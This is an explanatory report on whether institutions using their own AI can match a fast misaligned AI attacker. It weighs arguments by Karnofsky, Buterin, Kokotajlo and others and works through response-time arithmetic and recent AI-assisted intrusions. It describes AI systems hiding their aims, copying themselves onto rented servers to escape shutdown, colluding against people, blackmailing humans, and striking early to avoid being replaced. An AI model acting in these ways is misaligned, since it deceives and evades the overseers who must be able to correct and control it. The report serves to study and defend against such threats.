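# Can defenders with their own AI cancel a misaligned AI's speed advantage?

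## Why speed matters and what an AI defender is

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Suppose one is running as an agent, meaning that it takes a series of actions on computers instead of only answering questions, and it gets into a mid-sized company's network at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. An old password still works on a forgotten server. The agent finds the login for a second machine in the files there and moves on to that machine. At 2:20 the company's monitoring software puts a warning in a queue. The engineer who reads that queue is asleep, and so is the manager, the only person allowed to take the customer database offline. By nine, when the engineer opens a laptop, the agent has copied the database, deleted the backups and started copies of itself on rented servers elsewhere.

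A good human intruder has the skill for every step in this story. The agent wins because of its speed advantage, which is what an attacker gains by completing its steps before the defender can detect, decide and act. The weekend timing is also realistic. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and moved through its internal systems over a weekend. The company then improved its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

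One obvious response is for the company to have its own fast AI running, even at two in the morning. How much this helps depends partly on what "fast" means.

### Three meanings of speed

A single copy of an AI model can think faster than a person. Language models work through a problem by writing it out in small pieces of text called tokens, so tokens per second give a rough measure of how quickly one copy thinks. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a new service that runs the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times faster than the standard service. That is about 560 words a second, using the 1.33 tokens per word in Thompson's *Output per frontier AI model* (2026). The blogger Martin Alderson finds that a reader can skim at most about 100 tokens a second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection from 2025, equates 500 words a second with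 50 times human thinking speed, and by that measure GPT-5.6 Sol at its fastest already exceeds 50 times human speed. The measure is crude, because a model may need many more words than a person to get through the same step. An intruder also spends much of its time waiting for other computers to answer, and a faster model doesn't shorten that wait.

Many copies can also work at once. After a developer has trained a model, each further copy needs only the computing power to run it. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a narrower range of 33 to 171 million for the most capable models.

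Whether adding more AI agents speeds up work depends on the kind of work. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well their work can be divided, coordinated and combined. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large groups of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability. Large groups of agents are better suited to breaking into a network than to research, because attempts on different weak points hardly depend on one another, a failed attempt does little to set back the attack, and one success may be enough. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack led nowhere, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the attack still got through.

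Finally, an agent takes no breaks and hands nothing over to a colleague at the end of a shift. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job fills about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops puts in the hours of four people before any difference in pace comes into it. This is how Li and Bye convert their agents into the equivalent of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Unbroken work matters most in long attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated attack on a corporate network that runs to 32 steps. Human experts would need about 20 hours for it, according to The Decoder, which is half a working week. A version of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts in results that AISI published in May 2026. (A better-known figure, the "time horizon", measures something else. It gives the length of the tasks a model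 can complete, by how long they take people, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries a warning against reading it as the time an agent can run on its own.)

These advantages call for different remedies. A night shift would have closed most of the gap on that Saturday, because the company fell behind while its staff slept. A night shift helps much less against an agent that thinks fifty times as fast as the people on it, or against ten thousand agents that each try a different way in.

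### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

The worry extends beyond one company's database to AI takeover. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI could take over without being superintelligent. Older arguments usually imagined a system far cleverer than any human, which invents new weapons or manipulates people with ease. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky instead supposed that AI systems are only about as capable as people who work remotely from a computer, and asked how many of them there would be.

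Karnofsky assumed that training the first such system takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Whoever trained the system could then use the same amount of computing to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years) or some 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve US military personnel, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

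Speed matters because the number of copies could grow quickly. The copies can earn money, rent more hardware, and do research that makes each copy cheaper to run, so the population could soon reach billions. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an open conflict but takes little comfort from them, because people in civil wars and revolutions can quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of winning together.

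People could switch off the servers, which Karnofsky agrees would hinder the AI systems. But the systems could persuade, pay or blackmail human allies into renting property and servers for them, or make a company's machines appear busy with ordinary work while using them for something else. Once they had a modest base safe from shutdown, they could expand from it.

The number of AIs in Karnofsky's essay is no longer far-fetched. He had in mind a system arriving around 2036, but Li and Bye's estimate for the whole industry's hardware through 2027 overlaps with the lower hundreds of millions. (In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", and only for tasks that AI can do.) Models are further from the essay's scenario in skill than in number. In November 2026, Epoch's Kelly Hong tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch's own work,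 and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But breaking into computers takes a narrower set of skills than being a good employee, and AISI's simulated attack suggests that models are further along in it.

The essay's argument is also conditional. Karnofsky asks the reader to accept, for the sake of argument, that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, and leaves the reasons for other essays. The reply to the objection most relevant here, that many companies and governments will have AI and will hold one another in check, depends heavily on that assumption. The Cold Takes essay treats this "balance of power" as a reasonable answer to many horror stories, but as no answer if the AI systems share goals that differ from human ones and are willing to act together, because the defenders' systems would then side with the attackers.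 AI-equipped defence therefore answers the argument only if enough of the defending AI stays loyal. When AI systems instead cooperate with each other against the people they are meant to serve, it is called collusion.

### The terms, by way of a kitchen fire

An AI-equipped defender is an institution, such as a company, a hospital or a ministry, that uses AI systems to find weaknesses, detect attacks, recommend responses or carry them out. A fire in a restaurant kitchen illustrates the terms used to judge how well the defender does.

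Response time runs from the attacker's first detectable action to containment. In a kitchen fire, it starts with the first wisp of smoke and ends when the fire can no longer spread. It covers detection (the alarm sounds), assessment (a cook sees burning oil), decision (the cook chooses a fire blanket instead of water) and execution. Containment comes before repair, so the kitchen may stay shut for a month after the fire is under control.

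A false alarm is a signal of attack when there is none, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector. Acting on it is a false response. If the smoke detector controls the sprinklers in a restaurant, for example, burnt toast can flood the dining room.

A pre-delegated response is an action that people authorise in advance and a machine carries out when set conditions hold. A sprinkler head, for example, opens at a certain temperature even if nobody is awake. A milder measure is to give only the permission in advance, so that the person on duty can act without first waking a manager. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, lists "pre-authorized shutdown authority" over AI agents among the topics in a post-mortem of the Hugging Face attack.

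A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself but a person can stop it. Sprinklers in a restaurant would be an example of the first if they stayed shut until the manager turned a key, and of the second if they opened by themselves and the manager could close a valve. The second arrangement is faster, but the valve protects the dining room only if someone is watching and can reach it before the water does its damage.

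Parity means that the defender can stop an attack before it does irreversible harm about as reliably as if both sides moved at human speed. If builders switched to a material that burns ten times as fast, parity would return once better detectors and sprinklers saved about as many kitchens as before. Some kitchens would still burn down, as some always did, so a single attack by an AI can't show whether parity holds, whether the attack succeeds or fails. The analogy is limited because an attacker, unlike a fire, looks for the room without a sprinkler.

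### The defender's four jobs

An institution that wants to survive an attack has four things to do:

- Remove weaknesses before anyone uses them. The company in the story could have closed the old account on its forgotten server.
- Detect the attack, and work out what kind of attack it is.
- Decide what to do, which includes deciding how much disruption to accept on uncertain evidence.
- Act: cut machines off from the network, cancel passwords, shut systems down.

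Response time is the time defenders take to detect an attack, decide what to do and act. Removing weaknesses happens earlier, and it leaves the attacker with fewer ways in or makes getting through take longer.

AI may speed up some jobs more than others. Hugging Face reported that AI agents analysed the record of the July intrusion in hours, where the work would usually take days. That helps defenders understand an attack sooner, but it doesn't show how long people take to approve a response. When one of OpenAI's systems fails, its engineers use the company's fastest service to read logs, test explanations and prepare a fix. The engineers remain responsible for judgement and for putting the fix into use, so there is still a human in the loop and decisions are made at human speed.

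The Saturday break-in shows how much the difference can matter. The monitoring software took twenty minutes to raise a warning, and nobody read it for another six hours and forty minutes. A detector a thousand times faster would have shortened that seven-hour delay by less than twenty minutes. A machine with permission to disconnect the server could have done so at twenty past two, which might have saved the database. On another night, though, it might have disconnected a healthy server during a sale.

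The question is whether institutions that use AI for these four jobs can match a misaligned AI that plans and acts much faster than people. This report first sets out the argument that they can, along with its assumptions. It then covers where defenders lose time and tests the argument against the July 2026 attack. Capability and coverage come next, because even a quick defender may have weaker AI than the attacker or leave some way in unguarded. Where people are too slow to approve each step, they have to decide beforehand what machines may do without approval, so the report then covers this problem, which has a long history in missile defence, finance and computer security. The last part covers what people can still oversee when machines act in seconds, and whether they can trust the AI that defends them.

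## The argument that AI on both sides restores parity

Suppose the company in the Saturday break-in had bought a defending AI that runs all weekend. Whether that would have saved the database depends on five premises, and the general argument that AI on both sides restores parity rests on the same five:

1. Defenders will have AI of similar speed and skill to the attacker's.
2. They will deploy it where the attacks come.
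3. They will allow it to act in time.
4. It will be on their side.
5. Defence is not much harder than attack when both sides have equal skill.

A company that defends itself with its own AI can still lose its database for any one of five reasons. If its AI is weaker than the intruder's, it may not recognise that a login is stolen. If the AI watches every machine except one forgotten server, the intruder can enter there unseen. If the AI needs permission to disconnect anything, its request waits while the engineer sleeps. If the AI is disloyal, it might detect the intruder and raise no warning. And if the intruder needs only one way in while the defender has to check ten thousand, an equally good AI may still finish too late.

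A defender with much better AI than the attacker can cope with a harder job. But extra skill can't make up for disloyalty, because a very capable disloyal AI is worse than a weak one. The argument also needs all five premises to be true, which makes it less likely than it sounds. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. That figure is probably too low, since a government that takes the threat seriously enough to deploy AI widely would probably also settle in advance what the AI may do.

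The AI researcher Yann LeCun and others have suggested that the "good guys" could counter misuse of AI with more powerful defensive AI, according to *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, an explainer for newcomers. The explainer says the defending AI would need a strong advantage at all times, not just similar skill, because some technologies may favour attackers and making an AI safe may reduce its capability.

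### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the most detailed version of this argument in response to AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 covers open land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, where they silently infect almost everyone. A chemical spray then triggers the weapons, most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

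Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly the same, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can equip people's buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. Buterin expects slower progress than AI 2027 describes, but accepts its timeline for the sake of argument and asks what happens if both sides get the new powers.

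The biological case starts from measures that already exist or are under development. Ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet lamps remove germs from the air. Continuous testing could tell people within hours that they have an infection, and sequencing could detect new viruses, which the usual PCR tests can't do because they look for known sequences. New treatments could strengthen immune systems in general. Buterin guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3 and a crude immune boost by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. One person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would just about stop it from spreading. But Buterin's range for the total is 10 to 20, and measles would still spread after a tenfold cut. The figures also assume that almost everyone has the filters and takes the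 tests.

Filters and lamps are very useful against a fast attacker because they work before anyone knows about the attack. A lamp kills a virus at any hour without anyone's approval. AI speeds up the design and installation of filters and lamps, which happen before the attack, so this case depends very little on the premise about permission and more heavily on the premise about deployment.

Buterin argues that the measures could deter an attack, though he doesn't promise that people would win. If an attack would probably fail at least in part, an AI that already holds a powerful position has a reason not to try it. A biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and the measures don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems may fail to recognise).

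These defences save more than a few hobbyists only if three further conditions hold. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security in many places, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must be unable to talk people out of defending themselves. Buterin treats the first condition as a political choice that could go either way, and gives arguments for the other two.

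Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers in the end. Once software developers have AI that finds flaws, or proves that code has none, they can run it on every change before release and leave attackers little to find. Buterin supports this with a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of the most carefully written code, but the evidence is thin because the trendline comes from a survey by an AI research tool. Some bugs would remain where the main difficulty is working out what people want the software to do, and in programs that matter too little for anyone to spend money perfecting them. Buterin thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. Buterin also admits that many security experts are less hopeful, and that an attacker who alone had a brilliant bug-finder would uncover plenty of flaws at first. Proofs about code also miss much of what goes wrong in practice.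 For example, the intruder in the Saturday story used an old password, which no check of the server's software would have caught.

Buterin wants people to be protected against persuasion by an AI that runs on their own devices and acts in their interests. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and checks links and rumours. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI that is only slightly less capable. Buterin concedes that getting such a tool to everyone would be very hard in the time available in the AI 2027 scenario. It might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs.

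All three cases need the second-strongest AI to stay close to the strongest. In an interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that the ratio between leader and follower stays the same as long as every AI improves exponentially. If capability doubles every six months, a follower six months behind always has half the leader's capability. But growth may speed up. If capability starts doubling every month, a six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. The worst case would be a single leap, such as a new algorithm, that lets whoever finds it first make all the other discoveries before anyone else. Buterin therefore wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power, and considers it risky to build one dominant AI, even with good intentions.

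### Karnofsky's checks and balances

Buterin mostly assumes that some of the defending AI is loyal. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky looks for an arrangement that might protect people even if no single AI system were safe, and calls it "AI checks and balances".

Karnofsky's main example is a group of AI systems that developers train only to find, report and patch security flaws. A general-purpose AI with aims of its own might find a flaw and keep it for later, since one flaw is often useless without others. An AI that earns rewards only for reporting flaws has much less reason to withhold one. It has even less reason if several such systems each need to find something the others missed, because another system may report the flaw first. These systems could also find flaws that people would never notice, which are the ones Karnofsky worries about most.

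AI systems could also supervise one another by criticising plans, conducting random audits, or searching each other's inner workings for signs of unintended aims. The auditor would be trained differently from the system it audits. For example, one AI might be rewarded for answers that people rate highly, and its auditor for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading.

Karnofsky sees several ways that using AIs to audit other AIs could fail. The auditors might serve their own aims best by keeping quiet about the worst problems. Developers could make that harder by mixing very different systems, some of them deliberately limited, so that a deceiver would have to fool them all. People also might not be able to follow an argument between two AIs. Karnofsky compares them to an eight-year-old who has to decide who is right when one adult accuses another of lying. Methods that work on AI of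 roughly human ability may also stop working on far more capable AI without anyone noticing, and Karnofsky thinks this is most likely if developers race one another.

Checks and balances suit work that can be done before an attack, such as patching. During an attack, they may slow the response, for example if a manager has to hear two AIs argue before deciding whether to disconnect a server.

### Two kinds of takeover, and the law

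Defenders have more time to prepare for some kinds of attack than for others. In July 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, compared two kinds in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*.

In a gradual takeover, companies and governments come to depend on an AI that hides its real aims. It gains influence over factories and robots and strikes only once it is well entrenched. The defenders may have years, but for most of that time they don't know they need to defend themselves. Faster detection and response help little against an AI that people trust and that has not yet done anything suspicious, so this scenario most challenges the premise that the defenders' AI is loyal.

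The other kind is a "blitz" during development or shortly afterwards, when the AI may be superhuman at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning. It exploits existing weaknesses, for instance by attacking power grids, banks and communications or by blackmailing people, in the hope of surviving in the chaos. A cautious AI would wait for better odds, but the study cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model whose developer will replace it within months may have to strike as soon as it has any chance. An AI could also strike early because it overestimates itself.

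The argument that AI on both sides restores parity is weaker against a blitz, for two reasons. First, a blitz weakens Buterin's deterrence, which works much less well on an AI that expects to be deleted than on one with a strong position to lose. Second, defenders tend to face a model newer than any they have, because the attack starts inside the company developing it.

The study's most distinctive objection is that a loyal AI has to obey the law, because it acts for people or organisations that must obey it. A misaligned AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, steal money and use it to hire people. By nine o'clock on that Saturday, copies of the intruder were running on rented servers elsewhere. The company's AI could clean up the company's own network, but it would have no legal right to break into those servers and delete the copies.

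How much a defending AI may do therefore depends on who runs it:

- A private security firm can protect its clients' systems but can do little beyond them.
- The police have wider powers, within their own territory and once someone has broken the law.
- An army can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war.
- A security service can act in secret, but discovery may lead to escalation.
- An AI that advises a head of government, or itself performs the functions of a state, could do whatever the constitution allows.

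The owner's consent also matters. A company that finds its own AI is misaligned can let others shut it down. If the owner sees no danger, or wants the AI to take over, only the police could probably step in, and they would have to wait for a crime, which an AI that gained power through persuasion alone might never commit.

This asymmetry mainly affects the premise that defenders will let their AI act in time. It matters little when defenders only need to disconnect their own server, but a great deal when the attacker has spread across several countries. Operating legally also gives defenders advantages, including public trust, the ability to use money and staff openly, and help from the authorities. Governments could give defending AI wider powers, but according to the study, such powers might be dangerous in themselves and hard to pass into law.

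The Existential Risk Observatory also rated the balance between attack and defence in several fields, though it called its ratings speculative. It judged that biology strongly favours attackers and computer security moderately favours them, but found the balance unclear for persuasion of individuals. These ratings and Buterin's view can both be right, because the ratings describe 2025 and Buterin describes a world that has already built its defences. If so, the danger lies in the years between. The study adds that several imperfect layers of defence can together stop an attack, unless the attacker can win outright in a single field. A sufficiently deadly pathogen might be enough for that, however well defenders had secured their computers.

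### Yudkowsky's and Kokotajlo's objections

Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, answered Buterin point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), and others replied below it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI takeover, hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, but he noted that some people had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. He asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where the AI was that could talk these people out of their delusions, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even the Covid-19 pandemic had not led to the closure of laboratories that make viruses more dangerous, or to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic.

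The objection is about deployment, not defenders' skill. Defensive AI is no use until somebody pays for it, installs it and keeps it running, and people often do so only after harm has been done. That delay is tolerable for break-ins, because a company can learn from the first and prepare for the second, but there would be no second chance after a successful takeover.

Yudkowsky's examples are defences that nobody had a strong commercial reason to build in advance. A bank that loses money to intruders has such a reason, and Buterin points to protection from scams as a natural market for personal defensive AI. The objection therefore applies more to disease sensors in public buildings, which benefit everyone a little, than to better monitoring of a bank's network. However, the company with the forgotten server also had a reason to close the old account and had not done so.

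Kokotajlo concedes to Buterin that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027, and that slower progress would leave more time for defences. He also agrees that a friendly AI of comparable strength could, with careful preparation, foil any particular attack, such as the one with biological weapons. But he doubts that such an AI would exist. In AI 2027 the leading companies absorb or crush their rivals and nobody learns to make AI loyal to anyone, so the defences would come from the same misaligned AI. And he argues that secure computers would not be enough. France might protect its power grid and networks from the cleverest hacker and still lose to an army of robots and drones built in American and Chinese factories.

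Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario of three to five pages. He asked him to explain which defences people could start on today, where events depart from AI 2027, and how the misaligned AIs fail to take over by about 2035 even though political and business leaders trust them. Kokotajlo expected timing to be a problem. For example, perhaps nobody could build tools to protect leaders from persuasion until 2028, and by then the misaligned AI might already be working against anyone who tried.

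Writing a scenario in which defence wins is a fair test of the argument, because it is much easier to grant each premise separately than to tell a story in which all of them hold at once. At least one reader, Shanzson, tried this in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a version of the scenario inspired by Buterin. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, from the same month, contains a shorter story in which defence wins. LogiCore-7, an AI that manages logistics, passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself into other systems. Security software detects unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor flags the AI's excessive use of computing power. Other AI tools connect the two warnings and propose a plan, and human operators cut LogiCore-7 off.

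In that story, several layers of defence make up for one another's failures, as intended. But LogiCore-7 moves slowly enough for a crisis centre representing several organisations to meet, weigh forecasts and agree on a response. The plot depends on people approving the response in time, the assumption that a speed advantage threatens most. It also depends on all the defending AIs being loyal.

The researcher Tom Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that an attacker's lead of some months may matter less than it seems, since a takeover would take years and so would building the physical defences against it. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, worried that if all the leading AIs turn out to be misaligned, they may collude to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Davidson answered that this collusion might fail because any one of the AIs could expose the rest in return for a reward. People can back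 their promises with contracts and courts, while AIs plotting to break the law and deceive people are less able to guarantee their promises to one another. If Davidson is right, a defending AI wouldn't have to be loyal, so long as it did better by siding with people.

Finnveden favours offering such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover. People may never offer enough, and they may be unable to tell which accusations are true once AIs are far cleverer than they are. Davidson accepts that people might well fail to pursue useful deals, but notes that a few people could make an offer without waiting for all of humanity to agree.

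### Which premises later evidence bears on

The debate in 2025 relied mostly on thought experiments, but events since then provide direct evidence about some of its premises. AISI's simulated network attack shows how skilled an AI attacker can be. Testing whether a defender with an equally good model can keep up, or whether defence is harder, requires a contest with AI on both sides.

The Hugging Face break-in is evidence about deployment and permission. The company had AI that could analyse the intrusion in hours but improved its weekend alerts only after the attack, which fits Yudkowsky's pattern. The break-in bears on loyalty too, because the attacking agents belonged to OpenAI, which also sells AI to defenders. Buterin's biological case depends on how many buildings have filters, lamps and sensors, and a break-in at a software company provides almost no evidence about that.

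## Where defenders lose time, and how much of it AI can save

The premise that defenders will let their AI act in time amounts to a simple test. Defence succeeds if

detection + assessment + decision + execution < time the attacker needs to do irreversible harm,

where both sides count from the attacker's first detectable action.

The right-hand side depends on what the attacker wants. A company might have three hours to save its files from ransomware, but only five minutes to stop someone from copying its customer list. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for the key, and a company with good backups can recover as long as the attacker hasn't reached those too. But the company can't undo the copying of customer records, and stolen money can be hard to get back once the thief has moved it. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments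 at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned in November 2026 that AI-assisted attackers were triggering unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms.

Security firms often publish a different figure, the breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system they access to another. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, put the average for criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, 65 per cent faster than the year before. Each further machine the intruder controls gives the defender more to disconnect and more passwords to change, so 29 minutes is a reasonable deadline to use in an example, even though a breakout is not yet a disaster.

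### A worked example

The minutes in this table are invented, to show how the test works:

| | Detection | Assessment | Decision | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 10 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 130 |
| AI detects and assesses, a person approves | 1 | 1 | 20 | 15 | 37 |
| AI acts without approval | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 17 |

When people do everything, an analyst spends half an hour checking that the alert isn't a false alarm, and reaching a manager and getting a decision takes an hour. With AI, the manager receives a finished analysis and a proposed action, and answers in 20 minutes. Scripts halve the time needed to carry out the action.

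Against an attacker who needs 29 minutes, the company without AI is 101 minutes late, the company whose AI needs approval is 8 minutes late, and the company whose AI acts alone finishes with 12 minutes to spare. Faster detection wouldn't be enough for the second company, which would still need 35 minutes even if its AI detected and assessed the attack instantly. The outcome depends on the approval, which would have to take less than 12 minutes.

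This gives the company a reason to delegate approval to its AI even if it doesn't believe the AI has better judgement than the manager. Approval takes up more than half of the company's response time, and the company can remove it by changing a setting, whereas faster execution takes months of engineering. The pressure to delegate grows as attackers speed up. If the attacker needs 18 minutes instead of 29, the manager has one minute to answer, and human approval becomes a formality.

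Security companies also encourage defenders to delegate to AI. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* argues that defenders cannot fight autonomous AI with security operations run by hand and need "agents to fight agents". Palo Alto Networks sells such products, but the arithmetic would give its customers the same reason to delegate without any advertising. Delegation leads to more false responses, and deciding which actions to delegate despite them is a separate problem.

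If the attacker is ten times faster and needs 2.9 minutes, all three companies lose. The company that gave up human approval takes on the risk of false responses and still loses its data, because carrying out its response alone takes 15 minutes. To win, it would have to do that in under 54 seconds.

Some attackers are already this fast. The quickest breakout that CrowdStrike saw in 2025 took 27 seconds, more than 60 times faster than the average. Many ordinary attackers are also faster than average, so a company that needs 17 minutes to respond can stop the average intruder but will still be too slow for anyone who breaks out in ten.

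### Hutchins's argument about remediation

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks companies are buying AI for the wrong step. His essay *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on the MalwareTech blog in September 2026, is about the security operations centre, the team that reads a company's alerts. Vendors now sell AI agents that do its analysts' work.

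Hutchins argues that the most common failure comes after the software raises an alert, when the company reacts too slowly. In many companies, the team that handles alerts can't order remediation (removing the intruder and closing the ways back in). Other departments join the discussion, and it can take days to get from the first alert to finished remediation. An AI that handles alerts in milliseconds may not help stop even a human attacker in time if remediation takes 30 minutes and the average attacker breaks out in 29.

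AI also takes longer than milliseconds to handle alerts. Hutchins puts the speed of leading language models at 30 to 400 tokens a second, so they would need between 20 seconds and 4.5 minutes to process attack data as long as the essay. OpenAI's fastest service, at 750 tokens a second, would need about 11 seconds. This delay hardly matters against a 29-minute attacker, but a 2.9-minute attacker would succeed before the slowest of these models had processed the data.

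Companies cause some of the delay themselves. Many switch on every alert their software offers, so analysts work through a backlog of false alarms while the intruder carries on. AI could plausibly help, and Hutchins accepts that faster alert handling of any kind would make attackers fail more often if it stayed accurate, but he doubts AI's accuracy. An attacking AI mostly has to check whether its last step worked, while a defending AI has to combine many signals, work out where the intruder is and what they have taken, and avoid breaking anything important.

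Hutchins chose the hypothetical 30 minutes in the example to put the defender just behind the attacker, so it can't show how many companies would lose. The 30 minutes also covers more than containment, which can be much quicker than cleaning up afterwards. Hutchins points out that nearly all security software for individual computers can already cut a machine off from the network when a reliable alert goes off, without a language model. A company that has authorised this step beforehand can therefore respond quickly, while one that hasn't can be slow even with the best AI available. Hutchins would rather companies relied on networks that are hard for an attacker to move through.

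### Whether attackers use AI yet

Hutchins also claims that attacks automated with AI are "extremely rare", so nobody knows whether defensive AI would beat them. Criminals' rare use of AI wouldn't make a misaligned AI less dangerous, but it would mean that defenders have had little practice against AI attackers.

Attackers became fast without language models. The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. Breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to another group. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* cites a figure from the security firm Mandiant that the median time to that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group began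 installing the second group's software in advance. CrowdStrike reported an 89 per cent rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI, but Hutchins is right that this doesn't show that AI caused the faster breakouts.

Hutchins's evidence about what AI can do is weaker. The essay cites a test on AISI's simulated corporate network, where Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. It estimates that each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human intruders. But AISI had published a better result, six successes in ten attempts, four months earlier, which would halve the cost per success at the same budget per attempt.

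Hutchins writes that criminals have long automated the first break-in but still move through the network by hand, and that AI might speed up this second step. Since his essay appeared, Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, has reported that the security company Sophos found AI agents doing this for the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware. The criminals gave the agents stolen logins and a goal. The agents then mapped the network, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further guidance. People still handled the break-in and released the ransomware themselves.

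Microsoft published timings for another such attack in December 2026. The intruders entered an internet service provider through a web application and used CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform made for companies to test their own defences. They were querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered. By 13 minutes they had planted remote-control programs on three more servers, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). When the servers couldn't connect directly to the outside, the intruders routed the traffic through another machine within minutes.

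Microsoft says the provider contained the attack within a few hours, according to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026). The intruders reached the records in seven minutes, and even the company in the worked example that lets its AI act alone would have needed 17 minutes to stop them. Microsoft could not tell how the operator and the AI divided the work, so the attack's speed may partly reflect a skilled person. It saw similar behavior in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a national rail operator and a government body, but it couldn't tie them to one attacker or confirm that they involved the same platform.

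A broader count also shows growth. By mid-November 2026, the website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had collected 177 published reports of AI-linked attacks for that year, compared with 80 for all of 2025. AI did some of the attack work in 79 of the 177, up from 13 of the 80. The count has errors in both directions. Hutchins complains that every attack involving AI makes headlines while ordinary ones don't. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or wrote up.

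Google's researchers wrote in September that the more advanced attackers were beginning to let AI agents carry out whole sequences of steps. By the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had described recent break-ins that were highly automated. In November, however, Baciu wrote in *3AM Hits European Schools* that a ransomware attack on European schools was the first case the security company Bitdefender had handled that combined a human operator with an AI agent.

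Hutchins's phrase "extremely rare" is probably still right for attacks as a whole. A bare web server receives hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day, by the essay's estimate, and almost none of them need a language model. But the phrase is quickly becoming outdated for skilled work inside a network. Defenders are starting to get the practice they lacked, although mostly against AI that people direct.

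### The steps that AI shortens least

AI saves the most time on work that consists of reading and comparing, such as detection and assessment. It saves much less when a response has to wait for other systems or people.

Defenders lose time replacing stolen passwords. A company can disable a stolen password in a second, but every program that logs in with it stops working until it gets the new one. Hutchins finds that companies often leave stolen logins active for this reason. The team may then wipe the infected machine without realising that the intruder has already used the login to move to another, or the intruder may use it to come back a week later. After a break-in like the one at the internet provider, ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) recommends changing every database password and access key that the hacked application could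 read. An AI could save hours of searching by keeping an up-to-date list of which programs use which password. It can't do much to speed up the change when an old billing program accepts a new password only after an overnight restart.

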